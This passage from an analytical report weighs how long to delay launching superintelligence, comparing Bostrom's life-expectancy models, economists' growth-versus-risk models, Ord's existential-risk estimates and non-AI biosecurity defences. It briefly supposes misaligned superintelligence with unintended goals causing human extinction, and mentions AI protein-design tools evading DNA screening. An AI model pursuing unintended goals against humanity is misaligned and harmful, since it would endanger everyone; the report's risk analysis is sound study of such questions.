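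Longer lives matter a lot in the first three rows because the main reason to hurry is that people are dying. Discounting alone doesn't change this, because ρ cancels out of the numerator when life is equally good before and after the launch. Doubling the quality of life without discounting doesn't change it much either, since people who live for centuries lose little by waiting a few more years for something better. But if people discount the future and also expect a much better life after the launch, they have a reason to hurry even when hardly anyone is dying.

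In an extreme case, medicine developed without superintelligence could provide the full 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence didn't improve quality of life either, it would offer nothing worth any risk, and people should never launch it. If it doubled quality of life, then with a 3% discount rate they should launch it once the risk fell to 12%. The question of whether progress needs superintelligence would then cover everything that makes life better, not just medicine.

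Bostrom tests the same extreme case by letting the death rate fall to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible. With a 3% discount rate and doubled quality of life, the best pauses become longer, but not dramatically. They are longer still with a 1.5% rate, especially where the initial risk is very high. He attributes the small effect at 3% partly to discounting, which outweighs the death rate, and partly to safety research making most of its progress early.

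The timing rule shows why early progress in reducing the risk matters so much. Suppose the risk is 20%, the discount rate is 3% and life after launch would be twice as good. Waiting is then worthwhile only while research is reducing the risk by more than 14% a year if life expectancy is 40 years, or by more than about 5% a year if it is 400. If the rate of reduction falls quickly from well above 14% to below 5%, as Bostrom expects, much longer lives lengthen the best pause only slightly.

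Smaller medical advances would have even less effect. If life expectancy without superintelligence rose from 40 years to 50, the best launch date would be about two years later for people in the first row of the table and about one year later for people in the last row. Better cancer drugs found with AI tools could save a great many lives without changing that date much. Medicine developed without superintelligence would have to slow ageing itself to change the date by decades.

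### How likely is that without superintelligence?

Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could make a much longer delay worthwhile. They might come from weaker AI, from limited use of AGI, or from medical research that has nothing to do with AI. He thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. People could decide to wait before the treatments existed. If everyone became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could put off AGI for 50 years at about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years today.

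But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Some readers reasonably objected to this, because he models safety research in great detail while his main results assume that only superintelligence will greatly extend life. If other medicine had a 10% chance of giving people 400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would nearly double, from 40 years to 76. In the simple gamble, that lowers the limit only from 97% to 95%. A 50% chance would lower it to 84%. Even a modest chance could have a larger effect on timing, because people might wait to find out whether the treatments worked. Bostrom's models include learning whether AI is safe but not whether medicine is about to improve.

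He doubts a quick breakthrough mainly because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Systems just short of AGI might also make the world more dangerous, by helping people make biological weapons or provoking a war. He therefore thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall.

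Trials would also delay treatments designed by a superintelligence, perhaps by the usual ten years or so, and nobody can quickly confirm that a treatment will keep people alive for centuries. This hardly affects Bostrom's results. If treatments arrived ten years after the launch instead of immediately, the limit in the simple gamble would fall from 97% to 96%, and the launch risk in the first row of the table would still be 19%. Launching later would not avoid the ten-year wait, because it would still follow the launch.

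The need for trials is a stronger reason to doubt that anyone will greatly extend life in the next few years than in the next 30. If superintelligence is likely within five years, medicine developed without it will probably not extend life greatly before then. Delaying superintelligence for several decades, if people can do so, would leave time for several rounds of trials. The best length of a delay may therefore depend on how long a delay is possible.

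### Does the model overstate the cost of a short delay?

Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a yearly death rate of one in 40, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths will come decades from now. Assuming a constant rate of 2.5% places many of those deaths in the next few years.

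A one-year delay therefore leads to about a third as many deaths as Bostrom's models assume. If the timing rule used the actual death rate, the launch risk in the first row of the table would be about 6% instead of 19%, and in the last row about 16% instead of 26%. These levels would rise as people now alive grew older, so a 40-year delay would still be about as harmful as Bostrom suggests. But for the delays he considers best, mostly under ten years, his figures overstate the harm of waiting.

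People also differ greatly in how much they would lose from delay. On the assumptions of the first row, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch at a risk of 50%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk is 14%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch. Old people might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks younger people's wish to save their parents roughly balances this.

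### Would people accept the gamble?

Most people would turn down a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even though the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a figure from health economics studies. The adjustment is fairly small. With no discounting, someone with 40 years left would still accept the coin toss if heads gave them a little over 102 years. In the simple gamble, the limit would fall only from 97% to 93%.

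In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people's real preferences look anything like this. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and Bostrom leaves this preference out. Häggström considers it paternalistic to insist that people would favour the gamble if they understood their own interests.

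Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a permanent ban. The omission is a serious problem for Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because surgeons normally need a patient's consent even when an operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life. A vote would still leave difficulties, since a healthy majority might choose a delay during which a sick minority would die. But a calculation of average life expectancy can't show that either group has agreed.

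Bostrom's paper covers only existing people and, as it says, does not by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey tactic", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom states his restrictions openly, even in the subtitle, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is practical advice derived from models that leave out future generations. If those generations count, a launch at a risk of 19% would be much harder to defend, no matter how many people would die of old age during a delay.

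### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*) begins with higher consumption instead. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption doesn't grow.

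Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a year of AI that carries this risk but raises consumption by 10% is worth it. But as people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. By this reasoning, they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

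How long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years. That would make them 55 times richer and bring a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use AI at all at either value of γ.

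Jones's second model is closer to the choice people face. In it, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and the whole risk comes at once when people adopt AI. The first two rows of the table give his results for γ = 2. The last two come from variations on his model that are not in his paper.

| Growth without AI | Yearly death rate without AI | Growth with AI | Yearly death rate with AI | Highest acceptable risk |
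|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If AI speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1%, because someone who is already very rich gains little from more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. If other medicine halves the death rate without AI, as in the third row, the limit is only 4.3%. The 29% limit therefore depends almost entirely on AI being the only way to get the longer lives.

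This makes the necessity claim about medicine more important than the one about growth. If tool AI or better institutions could raise growth to 5% a year, as in the last row, the limit would fall further by only about three percentage points, whereas if they could halve the death rate, it would fall by about 25 points. The results also depend on γ. Jones finds that when γ is close to 1, people should accept a 35% risk even if AI does nothing for their health. He thinks values above 1 are more realistic, partly because a value of 1 or below implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

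Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's first model by letting the economy grow by 2% a year when people are not using AI and by spreading the risk over time instead of putting it all at the start. The results change most when extra consumption keeps most of its value, AI brings growth of 10% and the yearly risk is 1%. The best period for using AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the best choice changes from using AI for a while to not using it at all.

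In the rest of Houlden's cases, growth without AI makes only a modest difference. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, people soon become so rich that another 2% a year after that growth stops adds little to their well-being. So the claim that growth requires AI matters most when AI's advantage is moderate.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% safer, reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI growth of 30%, the pause makes people worse off in most of his cases because they have to wait for the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either people discount the future very little or the pause cuts the yearly risk to 0.9%. At best, the pause increases the value of the future by 3.27%. When it makes people worse off, the loss is around 0.4%.

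Houlden then calculated the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported that a coding error had affected those results. With the error fixed, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it had not been before the correction. His pause calculations also leave out any effect of AI on how long people live. If AI were the only way to halve the death rate, people would lose more from a pause than he estimates, but if medicine could do it just as soon without AI, they would not lose those extra years by waiting.

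## Is advanced AI needed to protect humanity from other dangers?

If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would also prevent all those later lives. Philosophers use the term "existential risk" for the chance of such a catastrophe, or of anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some people think only advanced AI can reduce this risk enough, which would make delaying it dangerous.

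In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with an apparent argument for haste. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support ten billion people. On these figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster.

But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity could flourish for one billion, a ten-year delay would shorten that future by a hundred-millionth. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected length by a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. On this view, a short delay matters only if it changes the chance that humanity survives. Bostrom made an exception for people who care only about those already alive, the group he considered in his 2026 paper.

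The ten-million-year figure depends on humanity staying safe for a very long time once it gets past today's dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed that high in every later century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add only about six years. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this kind of objection, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites his complaint that people have mostly asserted, without much defence, that we are living through a temporary "time of perils". According to a summary of his argument, reducing risk would be overwhelmingly valuable if people could eliminate most dangers. Anyone who thinks only advanced AI could eliminate them must also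 think the long future depends on building it.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

Every year brings some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered plague, so the total risk grows over time. Researchers call this state risk. Launching superintelligence carries a transition risk, which people face mainly once, at the launch. Delaying the launch adds to the state risk but may reduce the transition risk.

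Damon Binder proposed a simple rule in 2021 for deciding when to stop waiting. Let b be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and let P be the chance that launching superintelligence now would do so. Suppose a successful launch would end all the other dangers, and safety research reduces P by a share s each year. Another year of waiting improves the chance of survival as long as

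sP > b(1 − P)

so the best time to launch is when

P = b / (b + s)

This rule has the same form as the timing rule in the previous section, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction, which is much smaller than one person's yearly risk of death. If b is 0.1% and research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, whereas the earlier rule allowed a launch at 19%.

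Binder's rule still implies that humanity should not wait forever. If b never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity will certainly destroy itself eventually, so even a very risky launch is better than never launching.

A government may also care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, then by the same rule it should launch once the AI risk falls to 9%. Better safety techniques could then make the world more dangerous. If a new technique cut the AI risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch immediately, although humanity would be better off if it waited until the risk fell to 1%.

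### What ten years of waiting would cost

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave rough estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with unintended goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
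| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |

The dangers other than AI add up to about 9%. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little over 0.09% a year, or just under one percentage point in ten years. That is the cost of a ten-year delay if advanced AI would remove all these dangers at once. If launching today carried a 10% risk, the delay would be worthwhile as long as ten years of safety research brought the risk below about 9.1%. (Ord's own 10% for AI covers the whole century and allows for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, so launching today might be riskier.)

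The next table applies Binder's rule under different assumptions. In the row where AI removes only half the other risk, b includes only that half.

| Risk from other dangers in a century | Launch at this AI risk if research cuts it by 10% a year | Launch at this AI risk if research cuts it by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, and AI removes all of it | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 9%, and AI removes half of it | 0.5% | 4.5% |
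| 27%, and AI removes all of it | 3.1% | 24% |
| 0.9%, and AI removes all of it | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and other people's estimates differ from his by much more. *Critical Review of The Precipice* reassesses his figures for engineered pandemics and AI, and points out that his case for a uniquely dangerous period depends on such numbers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert estimated a 1% chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) estimated 0.01%.

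Advanced AI also probably would not remove all the other dangers. More than half of the 9% comes from Ord's "unforeseen" and "other" categories. Nobody can know whether AI would protect us from an unforeseen danger, and AI could make permanent tyranny easier. The row in which AI removes half the risk may therefore be closer to the truth than the first row.

By 2024 Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. None had changed enough for him to issue new figures. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence until someone made a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks humanity has not established that building it would be safe or legitimate. His estimates of the other dangers are consistent with this position, since they imply that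 waiting a few decades would add fairly little risk. But like Bostrom, he accepts that holding back could backfire, for example if many developers reached a point just below the limit and were ready to race.

### Does growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's long-run chances. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage in which the risk is 0.2% a year. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. Doubling the speed of progress would cut it to about 5%. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because the risk would continue forever.

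They also argue that later stages should be safer because, as in Jones's model of AI risk, people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Existential risk may therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when countries grow rich. In their simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

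That gain is close to the loss from a ten-year delay under Ord's estimates, but the agreement is not independent evidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a present risk of 0.1% a year to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and Ord's estimates happen to imply nearly the same risk.

Their result is about speeding up all technology together, whereas delaying advanced AI would slow one technology much more than the rest. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology would. If safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast other technology advances, speeding up the dangerous technology can even make survival impossible.

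The model also assumes that governments respond sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal.

Their argument is weakest where the danger comes from developing a technology in the first place. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing things faster brings the disaster forward without changing its probability, and stopping altogether is safest. Misaligned superintelligence looks more like this kind of danger. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, objects more broadly that whether faster progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, and we know very little about that. If some future invention would inevitably destroy us,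 we would lose a year of existence by reaching it a year sooner. He suggests trying to change which technologies arrive first instead of speeding them all up.

A permanent slowdown is more worrying than a short delay. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that long stagnation could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of technology, able to make terrible weapons but not to defend itself against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports this argument. With the values in their simulation, humanity can survive in the long run only if technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time, so that doubling the time elapsed eventually multiplies technology more than 32-fold. In the growth model from earlier in this report, a research workforce of fixed size would increase technology by only about 26% over the same doubling of time.

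Taken literally, this means that a world with a fixed number of human researchers is doomed. That would be a strong form of the necessity claim, although emulated brains could supply the missing researchers instead of AI. But the model makes safety depend almost entirely on wealth, when treaties or a single good invention might also make people safer. And if the risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 50% chance of surviving for 700 years, long enough to try many other remedies. MacAskill's worry is therefore a much better argument against stopping progress for centuries than against pausing one kind of AI for ten years.

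### Dangerous technology without advanced AI

If people can make great progress without advanced AI, some of that progress will be in dangerous fields. Biology is the clearest case, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Proposals to rely on tool AI would keep narrow biological systems and probably encourage them, since these systems could provide many of the medical benefits.

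Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon without AGI, using only a model with powerful biological abilities. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from such lopsided systems. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece with no data on how much these systems would help an attacker.

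The best public evidence concerns one safeguard, the software that companies making DNA to order can use to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that some of this software missed. Suppliers then improved the software, after which it caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team didn't make the toxins, so the study doesn't show how dangerous they would have been. Anyone using such a design would still need laboratory skills and materials.

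The design tools in the same study were narrow, and some were free to download, so a ban on advanced AI would not have affected them. But the suppliers also improved the screening without advanced AI.

General systems create a different problem, because they can explain things to people who lack training. Ord has warned that language models could increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic. Very few people want to cause one, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. Restricting general AI would reduce this danger while leaving experts with their specialised tools. Building advanced AI and selling it widely could give more help to both experts and untrained people. The calculation of the losses from a ten-year delay omits this possibility, because it assumes that a successful launch only reduces other dangers.

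### Could people build the defences themselves?

An article in Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Systems that could design a deadly virus might also quickly produce a vaccine, or even a universal vaccine against all such viruses, and AI might help stop asteroids and prevent famine. The article therefore warns that hampering AI could deprive people of tools they need to survive.

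Some of these defences already exist without advanced AI. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. In January 2020 Moderna chose the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing, manufacturing and approval took most of the rest of the year. Designing the vaccine faster could have saved two days at most, though better AI might have shortened some of the other steps or produced a vaccine that worked against many viruses before the pandemic began.

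Other defences don't require anyone to know which pathogen is coming. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in waste water samples to look for unfamiliar organisms that are spreading. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer, and would also reduce ordinary colds and flu. Tool AI could help to interpret the sequences and design treatments. Governments could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and limit access to the most dangerous biological models and data without restricting most research.

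The main obstacle to many of these measures is political. Ord pointed out in 2020 that the international body responsible for the treaty banning biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. He later found that Covid had led to disappointingly little new spending on defences against future pandemics. Advanced AI might make the defences cheaper, but it could not by itself make governments buy them. Ord also told Wiblin that even a superintelligence might need six months to 20 years of experience to do some senior jobs well. If dangerous biological tools spread within the next few years, advanced AI might arrive too late to help much, even if its development is not delayed.

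The case for needing advanced AI would be stronger if attackers could invent new pathogens faster than people with good tools could respond. Advanced AI might also be the only defence against somebody else's advanced AI, but that need would not arise if an agreement kept everyone from building it.

Ordinary defences would change the best length of a short delay only slightly. If they halved Ord's risk from engineered pandemics, the risk from other dangers during a ten-year delay would fall from about 0.9% to about 0.8%. They would matter much more under a permanent ban. If the total risk from other dangers stayed at 9% a century, humanity would have a 61% chance of destroying itself within 1,000 years. If people could halve that risk every century without advanced AI, the chance of humanity ever destroying itself would be only about 17%. Launching superintelligence would then improve humanity's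 chances only if superintelligence carried a lower risk than that.
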